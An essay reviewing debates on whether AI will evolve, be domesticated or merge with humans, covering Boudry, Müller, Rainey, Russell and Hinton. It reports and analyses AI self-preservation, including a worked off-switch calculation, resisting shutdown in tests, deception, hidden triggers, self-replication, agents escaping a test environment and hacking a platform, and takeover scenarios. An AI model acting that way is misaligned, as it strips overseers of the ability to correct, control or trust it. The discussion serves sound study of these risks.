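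Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and used the same process to produce pit bull terriers. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An army would also be domesticating autonomous weapons if it kept the ones that killed most efficiently.

Boudry and Friederich also distinguish selfish genes from selfish individuals. A biologist could say that a cocker spaniel's genes use floppy ears to trick people into breeding more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich call such talk misleading rather than false, since people's liking for floppy ears already explains the breeding. They would call an AI system selfish only if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. For Hendrycks, a selfish system needs no goals, only behaviour that spreads it to the detriment of humans. A recommendation system that people breed to keep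 users scrolling could be selfish in his sense but not in theirs. So even if they are right that breeding won't produce selfish AI in their sense, bred AI could still do a lot of harm.

Boudry and Friederich's argument also depends on companies breeding for safety under commercial pressure. They point to nuclear power, which early critics expected to become more dangerous as suppliers competed on cost and speed, but which became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. In aviation, security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But nuclear regulators know which failures to look for, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that nobody can list the ways it might fail. Engineers also understand AI models much less well than reactors. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked in similar ignorance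 for most of history, though they admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made new potato varieties poisonous.

All this assumes that people control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral and competed for computing time and money. After many generations, such systems might well resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a superintelligent AI might instead plan its own evolution, since it would have little reason to rely on something as clumsy as blind selection. But AI systems that bred themselves by their own criteria would be just as far outside human control.

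Feral organisms keep some traits from domestication. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, describes how domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, though some return to it anyway. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reader commenting on Boudry observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might start out equally tame. How long it stayed tame would depend partly on how fast it reproduced, and software can reproduce much faster than dogs.

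### Selected to please

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces drives to natural selection. An organism dies if it stops rebuilding itself, so natural selection has given organisms internal mechanisms that stand in for it. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls these vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could poison it, so selection can work without the animal dying. Humans have a vast number of these selectors, including pain, thirst, fear and attachment, and together they make up what we value.

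A language model doesn't rebuild itself. If its data centre loses power, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Users set its goals, and technologies spread by being useful to them. Heylighen concludes that selection makes AI submissive or even sycophantic rather than domineering, which he considers a danger of its own. Some people have become paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their pathological thinking.

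His conclusion fits the domestication argument well, including the harm that selective breeding can cause. People buy pugs because they like flat faces, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result. With AI, the customers themselves may suffer from getting what they like. The remark about data centres is less convincing because it describes a model that only answers questions. An agent that controls a computer might restore its own power supply because it needed power to finish a job.

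### The exchange over evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues discuss the domestication argument in their April 2026 paper. According to Stuff, they accept that catastrophe is less likely if humans control AI the way breeders control animals, but they find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them on his blog, and PNAS later published a shorter version of his reply.

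Their main objection is that breeding for intelligence, unlike breeding for milk, may make a population harder to control. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess engines for playing strength for decades, and engines that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than earlier ones. He says a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

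Chess engines show that an AI can become enormously more skilled without developing any wish to escape. But Müller and colleagues were worried about ability as well as motive, and chess engines don't answer that half of the objection. A chess engine can only choose legal moves, and no legal move disables a power switch or copies the engine to another computer. An agent that writes and runs code has far more options. People also never had to outwit a chess engine to stay in charge of it, the way farmers sometimes have to outwit a bull.

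Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. Users, hobbyists and competitors all shape how a model with public weights develops. To them, this seems closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry answers that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of people making separate, often unconscious choices. He thinks people's varied tastes, which produced many breeds of dog, also make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

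Boudry is right that breeding by many separate groups is still breeding. But a disaster might not require convergence. Suppose a thousand groups breed AI agents independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting a lineage reproduce without control. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. Boudry thinks a release is probably bound to happen at some point, by accident or through malice.

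The traits selected for can also change after a model leaves its maker. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, or a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry accepts this and says that such harms come from human intentions, as when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. This argument attributes the harm to selective breeding instead of blind evolution, but it doesn't make the harm any smaller.

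Boudry has the better case on how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues say some current research is edging towards an ecosystem scenario, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems used in the tests, and that an agent's scores largely determine whether it is picked to produce new versions. He contrasts the program with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra although nobody selected for them, but Tierra runs in a closed environment. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for such cases, which would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

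The two sides have come closer on this question. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while AI has had none. In their reply, Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus and said that AI may be only at an early stage. Their comparison was meant to show that people knew the routes by which animal diseases reach humans and could have constrained them with stricter regulation.

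### Computer viruses and feral AI

Even if some AI goes feral, Boudry doesn't expect it to end the world. He accepts that attempts to destroy it would select for the versions that are hardest to destroy, but he expects the outcome to resemble the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. A new virus may gain a temporary advantage, but defenders catch up, and after decades neither side has won for good. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

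Computer viruses are a weak precedent by the standards of Boudry's own work with Friederich, which classes most of them as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves but have no source of mutations. Some do alter their own code, as Boudry notes, but only because a human author designed them to disguise themselves that way. Decades of malware therefore mostly show how people fare against human attackers whose programs can copy themselves.

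Boudry also mentions that humans drove several large Pleistocene animals to extinction, an exception to the rule that predators rarely finish off their prey. He argues that this contest was between a technologically adept species and large, dumb animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on the human side. That is a reasonable hope, but it makes people's safety from feral AI depend on whether domesticated AI is trustworthy.

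### What testing can miss

Müller and colleagues doubt that breeders can know this, since tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model failed disastrously once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Testers would need about three million tasks for a 95 percent chance. If customers then gave the model a hundred million tasks, it would fail disastrously about a hundred times.

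Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. This shows that breeding can work without knowledge of the inner mechanism, but it doesn't answer the biologists' objection because it doesn't address rare failures. When an apparently gentle dog attacks someone, the harm is local, and growers can withdraw a poisonous potato. But all copies of an AI model share the same flaws, and a single failure might do far more damage than a dog can.

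The dispute about deception is harder to settle. In their first paper, Müller and colleagues said that models already deceive, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks the models are continuing a story. They learned from human writing, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would say, much as it will declare its love in a romance. He adds that real deception needs a stake in the outcome. A moth doesn't know that its wing pattern fools birds, but the genes for the pattern spread because the birds are fooled. Boudry says a deployed model has no such stake, because its future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

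That seems too strong, since training can reward false answers that fool the people scoring them. Developers can also use customers' reactions to one model to train the next. And if an agent plays a rogue AI while it has access to real accounts, any damage it does is real. Boudry acknowledges that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. His explanation is also a problem for Zador and LeCun, because a machine that never evolved may still learn self-protective behaviour from the writing of humans, who did evolve.

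Boudry and Friederich had earlier objected to stories in which AI survives selection by lying. A system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the lie can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is correct for deliberate lies, but a trait can also survive selection without deceit, as resistant bacteria survive an antibiotic without planning to. Because of how its training went, a model might misbehave only in situations that testers never create, and it would pass the tests without hiding anything.

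Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. The biologists describe this as a capability that could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, not as evolution itself. Boudry's latest essay doesn't discuss the experiments, though he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Both sides support the same central rule and disagree mainly about how much caution to add. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious threats. They go further than the declaration when they say the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can kill. During the pandemic, several countries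 suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His example counts against the stronger version of the principle but not against cost-effective measures, which he apparently thinks include a ban on self-replicating agents.

### Self-preservation without evolution

An AI system might also protect itself for a reason unrelated to ancestry. A system can usually achieve its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running and has more resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a line Quillette quotes, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A capable system could therefore seek survival and power as means to a different goal. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because many different goals lead to the same means.

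Suppose a robot scores $V$ points for delivering coffee, there is a probability $p$ that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch costs it $c$ points of effort. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect $(1-p)V$ points. If it disables the switch, it gets $V - c$. Disabling the switch is better whenever

$$pV > c$$

With $V = 100$, $p = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the robot's expected score is 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. The calculation is the same if the task is something other than coffee.

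Designers can change the result by subtracting 20 points for touching the switch. Disabling it then earns only 79 points, so the robot leaves it alone. Steve Omohundro, who gave an early version of the argument, allowed for this when he said that AI systems would have a strong drive to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". But the penalty covers only the actions the designers thought of. If the robot can instead lock the door on the person coming to switch it off, again losing only one point, it can still score 99.

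The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't mention reproduction or selection, so showing that breeders can produce docile AI systems doesn't refute it. Boudry and Friederich say that instrumental convergence is outside the scope of their paper, which is fair in an answer to Hendrycks. The omission matters more in the later exchange, where Boudry says that a desire for self-preservation must come from direct programming or blind selection. He is assuming that instrumental convergence isn't another source of that desire. In Quillette he calls its assumptions about thought and motivation contested.

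Boudry's reason, given in his latest essay, is that "goal" has two meanings: evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and belong to a coherent self, whereas programmed goals are narrow and temporary and involve no self. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects even a superintelligent AI to sit and wait for input. But a narrow goal is enough to give the coffee robot a reason to guard its off switch until the coffee arrives, though not afterwards.

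This affects how we should interpret tests in which models resist shutdown. In a comment thread at Human Progress, one participant notes that models that resist in one set-up comply fully in another, depending on the wording, and takes this as evidence against instrumental convergence. Another replies that instrumental convergence doesn't require a stable drive. That seems right, because a system that protects itself to complete a task should stop protecting itself when the task changes. But the results don't establish that the models reason this way, because role-play would also vary with the wording.

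Readers raised a more serious case with Boudry after agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One reader called this functional self-preservation. That interpretation is debatable, but the agents met Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication, since people controlled which models OpenAI built and ran. People can evidently control a system's reproduction and still lose control of what it does.

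Heylighen argues against instrumental convergence by criticizing Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into them. To eliminate every obstacle, such a machine would have to account for hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living human, along with all the ways its countermeasures might interact. Heylighen argues that no computer could do this. Even chess, with about 30 options in each of about 60 turns, allows some $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe.

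But chess engines beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible move sequences. They also protect their queens, although the goal is only checkmate, because a queen is useful in almost any plan. Similarly, a machine that can't foresee every obstacle may still notice that someone is about to turn it off.

Heylighen is more persuasive when he argues that language models don't maximise any single quantity. They absorb many values from human writing, and these restrain one another, so a model asked for more paperclips won't propose making them from people. Likewise, the coffee robot wouldn't disable its off switch if it cared enough about obeying its owner. But Heylighen still expects milder cases. In his example, an assistant with no survival instinct and no wants of its own might look for material to blackmail its user's boss in order to save the user's job. He relies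 on guardrails to prevent this, by which he means training models to refuse unethical actions.

*Instrumental succession* (2026) describes how people could lose control of AI even if it has no final goal of its own and never plans a takeover. People value AI for what it helps them achieve, so they give it more power and more responsibility for its own improvement, much as if breeders gradually let their animals take over the breeding. The AI's growth may eventually exceed people's ability to direct it.

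## AI and humans as symbiotic partners

The domestication argument works only while the breeder stays in charge. Other writers compare humans and AI to organisms that live together and rely on each other, and call them symbiotic partners. Biologists also count parasites such as tapeworms as symbionts, so anyone who predicts a symbiosis with AI still has to say who would benefit and why that would last.

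### Licklider's fig tree

The classic statement of the idea is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). It begins with a fig tree that only one species of wasp pollinates. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp, whose larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, can't eat without the tree. Licklider quotes a definition of symbiosis, "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms", that doesn't mention benefit to either side. The mutual benefit comes from his choice of example, and some other wasps would not have illustrated it, because they lay their eggs in figs without pollinating them.

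Licklider had a practical reason to want a computer as a partner. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, then compared them in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take. One man's record of himself is thin evidence, and he says he may not be typical, but his proposed division of labour between people and computers follows from it. People set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that nobody programmed for. Computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run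 simulations and draw the graphs.

In 1960 people had to work a problem out completely before a computer could help with it. Licklider gave the example of a commander directing a battle who formulates his problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and gets a twenty-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. Licklider wanted computers to respond fast enough to help people frame a question as well as answer it. He didn't consider a system symbiotic if engineers had tried and failed to automate it fully and the remaining people were there "more to help than to be helped".

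Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought machines might well outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be doing significant military thinking alone by 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but he said the fifteen years might be ten or five hundred.

The fig tree stops being a good model here because it can't learn to pollinate itself, so it goes on needing the wasp. Licklider's computer needs people only for what it can't yet do, and the arrangement ends when it can do those things too. Some biologists compare humans and AI to the partners inside a complex cell, which is a much tighter bond.

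### How two microbes became one cell

Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex (eukaryotic) cells, which keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. These cells descend from a merger of two simpler microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, perhaps two billion years ago. The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, and the bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release most of the energy our cells use. Biologists still disagree about how the merger began. One hypothesis is that the archaeon first lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off as waste. The archaeon eventually gained a partner that could use oxygen to get far more energy out of food, and the bacterium gained shelter and a steady supply of food.

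Over time the bacterium lost most of its genes. Some became useless inside a cell that already supplied what they made, so mutations could destroy them without doing any harm. Others moved to the nucleus, because when a mitochondrion breaks down, pieces of its DNA occasionally end up in the chromosomes there. If the cell can make the protein from the nuclear copy and deliver it to the mitochondria, they no longer need their own copy and eventually lose it. Genes very rarely move back. Human mitochondria have kept 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins, and they depend on genes in the nucleus for more than a thousand other kinds of protein. A mitochondrion can't live outside the cell because it lacks the genes for most of its parts, and almost no complex cell can live without mitochondria or something derived from them.

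Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition, in which entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in 1995. Szathmáry also co-wrote *Evolvable AI* with two other scientists. In fraternal transitions the parts are related, as when the descendants of one cell stay together and form a body. In egalitarian transitions the parts are unrelated, as in the origin of the complex cell.

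The symbiosis camp's best answer to Hendrycks is the egalitarian kind of evolutionary transition, in which unrelated organisms combine into one. Hendrycks argues that AI has no evolutionary reason to look after humans because the two aren't related. But the archaeon and the bacterium that combined to form the first complex cells weren't close relatives either. Their interests aligned because neither could reproduce without the other, and a mitochondrion that destroyed its cell died with it.

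### Inheriting a parent's AI

Paul Rainey, who studies the evolution of cooperation in bacteria at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks that humans and AI could come to share a fate in the same way. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) addresses how a collective begins to reproduce. Natural selection can make a collective better at reproducing only if it already reproduces, so selection can't have started the process. He proposes that the collective's surroundings can make it reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

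In one thought experiment, reeds stand well apart in a pond. Cells need to be near the surface to get oxygen, and they can stay there by holding on to a reed. A cell that settles on a reed grows into a mat around it. The mat can't float, so it eventually gets too heavy and collapses, and cells from a mat on another reed colonise the empty place. The cells can't form an organism, yet the mats now vary, die and leave offspring mats that resemble them. Cells that make durable mats leave more descendants in the long run than cells that just divide quickly. Given enough time, the mats may evolve a life cycle of their own and no longer need the reeds.

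Rainey's colleagues tried something similar with two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each new community. Green cells grow faster, and when the researchers chose the survivors at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, which look yellow, the mixture lasted.

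Heredity is poor in this set-up because a sample of 100 cells from an equal mixture will, by chance, contain anywhere from about 40 to 60 green cells 19 times out of 20. Rainey expects continued selection to favour cells that interact in ways that restore the balance. In mathematical models such interactions do evolve, and they keep working after the scaffold is gone. The experiment did not show such interactions evolving. Its partners had conflicting interests and stayed together because researchers kept throwing out the communities in which one partner was winning.

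The scaffold for humans and AI would be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new device for each child. Humans already reproduce and inherit, and the copying would let the AI do the same without building anything into human genes. Rainey thinks something like this already happens when parents hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions. He suggests that inheritance from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, because two competing sets of contents might conflict at the child's expense. He sees "little difference" in principle between such a law and the early stages of the complex cell's evolution.

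He is much less impressed by the idea of humans merging with one another, as bees do in a hive. That would take rules assigning people to groups and forbidding them to have children outside their group, and he thinks individuals would break them as soon as enforcement stopped. He says a society that did evolve a queen and sterile workers would be "truly horrific" to people as they are now.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to hammers, which affect people's survival, evolve in design, and pass from parents to children. Rainey accepts most of this, but replies that AI learns from its user and responds in real time, so dependence can grow much faster. That difference is real, but it concerns how quickly the partners would adapt to each other. A law requiring parents to hand down their hammers would meet the formal conditions for a new individual about as well as his law does,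 which suggests that meeting the conditions means little by itself.

### A partner made from within

Two years later, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, put the question to a wider audience in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025). They imagine an AI system spread throughout society that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them, but doesn't replicate. In the extreme case, the AI would coordinate human behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. They concede that the likeness to the complex cell "is not perfect", because the cell came from two lineages that had each reproduced independently, whereas people made AI.

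Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, builds a theory around that imperfection. In an autogenic transition, a lineage itself produces a component and then incorporates it into its own reproduction. Most products never get that far. A duplicated gene may change an organism a good deal and remain just part of it, and language changed the course of human evolution without becoming half of a new organism. A few products become separate lineages. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, for example, began as cells of a single animal and now spread from one animal to another. Rainey's nearest precedent for a product joining its maker's life cycle comes from experiments with microbes, in which mutant cells that at first exploited a group ended up founding new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies.

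He describes three ways AI might be involved. The important difference is whether the composite of human and AI reproduces.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that shape human life | No, developers retrain and update it | No |
| Independent AI lineages in partnership with humans | Yes, by itself | Yes, if the two become reliably coupled |
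| AI that children receive from their parents | When people copy it for a child | Yes |

Rainey says that today's large language models broadly fit the first route. They can act as a scaffold by changing which people do well, but he places them largely outside full Darwinian individuality because the human-AI composite has no offspring. This is a problem for the 2025 article, which described a non-replicating system. Another problem arises if everyone uses the same AI, because composites would then differ only as people already do, and selection among them would be selection among people.

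The second route most closely resembles the history of the complex cell and is the most dangerous way to begin. It requires AI lineages that copy themselves and vary without human help, which Müller and colleagues want to prevent and Boudry would ban. Rainey (2023) warned in a magazine column that self-replicating AI could spread rapidly beyond human control. He expects conflicts of interest on this route, which the partners would have to contain by policing, sanctions or choosing other partners. The route could lead to a partnership, but it could also lead to something like the cancers in Rainey's paper.

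He considers the third route the clearest candidate. On this route, children have to inherit the pairing and whatever makes it work. Suppose impulsive parents do unusually well with a cautious assistant and have more children as a result. If the children inherit the impulsiveness but get an ordinary assistant, they lose the advantage, and selection cannot strengthen it over generations. The model's weights are a poor candidate for the inherited part, because a company's customers mostly share them. Differences between families would have to come from the assistant's settings, its stored memories and what it has learned about its users.

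Rainey's business example is more realistic, since it requires no law about children and might appeal to investors. Firms compete but don't normally have offspring. A firm that encoded its routines, training methods and decision procedures in a portable AI system could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it, and the new firm would resemble its parent. Market competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that spread best.

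### Intelligence by merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who founded its Paradigms of Intelligence group, thinks that intelligence has always grown through mergers and that AI is the latest instance. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that he builds on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that mergers between different organisms, known as symbiogenesis, played a key part in the evolution of cells.

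Some of his evidence comes from computer experiments, which his team began with a pool of short programs made of random symbols. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the combined program, which could overwrite parts of itself, and split it in two again. Eventually programs appeared that copied themselves. Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this process with the usual Darwinian account of random mutation and selection, because small replicators merged into progressively bigger ones. The contrast is overdrawn. Although merging explains where a new kind of program comes from, the program becomes common only by leaving more copies than its neighbours, which is selection by Lewontin's conditions.

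Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. According to Harvard Gazette, he traces the human "intelligence explosion" to when people began to live and cooperate in societies, which he counts as a major transition. The abstract of his talk at the Berkman Klein Center presents life, brains and AI as stages of one process, "computational symbiogenesis". The blogger Bownds (2026) paraphrases him as saying that corporations, religions and markets are already superintelligences, and that adding AI to human thinking is a step like the one from simple microbes to the complex cell. On this view, it makes little sense to describe AI as an invader.

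Much of this is right. Nobody could make a phone alone, and language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so human thinking went into them from the start. But Agüera y Arcas uses "major transition" more loosely than Rainey does. Rainey separates transitions that change how living things store and pass on information, as language did, from those that also produce a new unit of selection. Human societies don't qualify as the second kind, he says, because they don't leave offspring societies as beehives leave offspring hives. The distinction matters for safety because partners, such as those in business, can be far cleverer together than apart and still cheat each other. The two microbes came to share an interest because they reproduced together, and a merger of minds doesn't provide that.

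### Pairs that come apart

Rainey acknowledges that humans and AI don't yet reproduce together either. In 2023 he called a transition "imminently realizable". The 2026 paper only sets out how to recognise a transition and doesn't predict one, according to its press release, the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

The biologists do claim to see growing dependence already. In their examples, reported in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI systems influence whom people meet, which careers they follow and what education they can get, and people who rely on AI to remember and decide for them may find it increasingly difficult to manage without it. These are reasons to expect people to keep using some kind of AI, but they don't tie anyone to a particular one, and users switch models whenever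 a better one comes out. If each person had a 10 percent chance per year of changing assistants, only about 7 percent would still have their original one after 25 years, roughly a human generation, and about half a percent after 50 years. If people took their stored memories with them, part of the pairing would survive. Otherwise Rainey's law would have to restrict switching as well as require copying, and people would probably resent that.

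A bigger difficulty for the third route is that selection among families is slow. Parliament could pass the law in a week, but selection has to wait for children to grow up and have children. Even if one kind of human–AI pair left twice as many descendants per generation as the others, it would need more than 300 years to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. With a 10 percent advantage, it would need about 2,400. At that pace, habit and convenience would make people dependent long before selection did, although Rainey expects selection to do so rapidly. His business composites could turn over much faster, and so could ideas, which *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes as replicators that computers now copy quickly and easily. The paper suggests that human–AI pairs might in time become a unit of selection under pressures "increasingly opaque to human values".

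Humans could also depend on AI without sharing a mind with it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, points out that a composite could count as an evolutionary individual without thinking as one. Shi ranks human–AI relations on five levels. A driver may be helpless without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside aid, and Shi calls this kind of support common today. At the fifth level, human and AI would maintain a joint memory of events, use it across many areas of life, and each be able to revise what the other retrieves. Shi says nobody has established that this exists. Researchers could test for it by checking whether correcting the AI's record changes what its user later remembers.

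### What the parts give up

Even a successful merger could leave humans with less autonomy. In a 2026 paper, Rainey says that the parts progressively lost their autonomy in every known major transition. Cells in a body, for example, can't reproduce as they please, and the body treats those that try as cancer. When an archaeon and a bacterium merged to form the complex cell, the archaeon's side became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Rainey warns that humans could end up "as the mitochondria", essential but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them. In his business example, firms would probably hire and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines.

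Agüera y Arcas uses mitochondria to reassure people. In the summary that accompanies a transcript of his talk for the Long Now Foundation, he expects human thinking to find a new role, much as the ancestors of mitochondria did inside larger cells. Mitochondria have done extremely well by the biologist's measure, since there are far more of them than if they had stayed free, but that kind of success is an odd consolation to offer a person.

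Hochberg replies to this worry that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, he says that many of life's transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is true of the merged wholes, but it doesn't tell us how their parts fared, and humans have plans and friendships to lose, which bacteria, as far as anyone knows, did not. We also see only the mergers that lasted, which partly explains why they look stable. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process so that humans keep their agency, though heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that they doubt existing tools are adequate.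 In an earlier paper, Rainey was more worried about who would do the steering. A state or religious group that controlled what passed from parents' devices to children's could bias a whole population towards its own goals.

Being essential may not be permanent, either. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of chinchillas, descends from cells that had mitochondria but has lost them completely. It gets its energy another way, and it seems to have acquired from bacteria a replacement for the one other mitochondrial function it needed. No mitochondrion is known to have gone back to living without a host.

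## Humans no longer at the top of the food chain

Rainey's worry about mitochondria applies to humans who have merged with AI. A more common worry, which doesn't depend on a merger, is that AI may soon surpass the intelligence that has let humans dominate other species. People often describe this as losing our place at the top of the food chain, although the arguments have little to do with predation.

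### Gorillas, chickens and tigers

Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he says the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He used the comparison again in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

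Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's neural networks possible, said in an interview for RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025) that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be "the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". He thinks being overtaken by AI would be bad for people because "we'd no longer be needed". In another interview, quoted in mindrevolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked how many examples there are of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and his interviewer answered zero.

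*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), begins with his pet rabbit biting him. A tiger would have killed him, which is why people mostly keep pets weaker than themselves. Smith thinks AI may already have overtaken humans in intelligence, and that we will spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger". He is fairly cheerful about this, and had said in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) that he wasn't very afraid of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. Boudry quotes him as expecting AI to be "pretty nice to us" and to let people live as "well-cared-for pets".

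### From intelligence to power

All three men rely on roughly the same inference:

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI will become more intelligent than humans.
3. AI will then be able to gain similar power over humans.
4. So what happens to humans will depend on what AI does.

AI could treat humans well even if humans were no longer at the top of the food chain. Mountain gorillas, for example, have recovered from a few hundred animals to just over a thousand because governments, rangers and vets protect them, but people still decide what happens to the gorillas.

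The writer Kevin Kelly disputes the first two steps by denying that intelligence is a single scale on which one mind can rank above another. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans therefore aren't smarter than chimpanzees, but that doesn't protect chimpanzees from humans. This reply seems right, because a species can end up in charge without being better on every dimension.

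A better objection is that brains alone did not give humans their power. People had brains about as large as ours well over 100,000 years ago, and for most of the time since then they were little threat to gorillas as a species. An unarmed person is still in serious danger from an angry gorilla, however clever the person is. Transpolitica lists technology, strength of numbers and cunning as the ways humans control stronger animals. Only cunning is individual intelligence. Technology and strength of numbers took a very long time to build up, through many people learning from one another.

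This makes the first step less secure, but it may not help us much. AI models learn from what people wrote down, so they don't have to repeat those 100,000 years, and one set of weights can run as thousands of copies. They could have the knowledge and the numbers almost from the start.

Hinton's question about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Humans are the only species with such a large lead in intelligence, so nearly all the cases come from one species. At a conference in August 2025, Hinton himself gave an exception, a baby who controls its mother. This works because mothers care about their babies, so the smarter party's motives can matter more than its intelligence.

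That is the gap between the fourth step and a prediction of disaster. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual argument for catastrophe before criticising it. The argument's first premise is that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Many writers fill the gap with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

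Boudry goes further in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. He can imagine a superintelligence that "simply sits there, understanding without striving", and he thinks Russell and the others are projecting human ambitions onto machines. He quotes Steven Pinker's joke that women are already an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming a ruthless conquistador.

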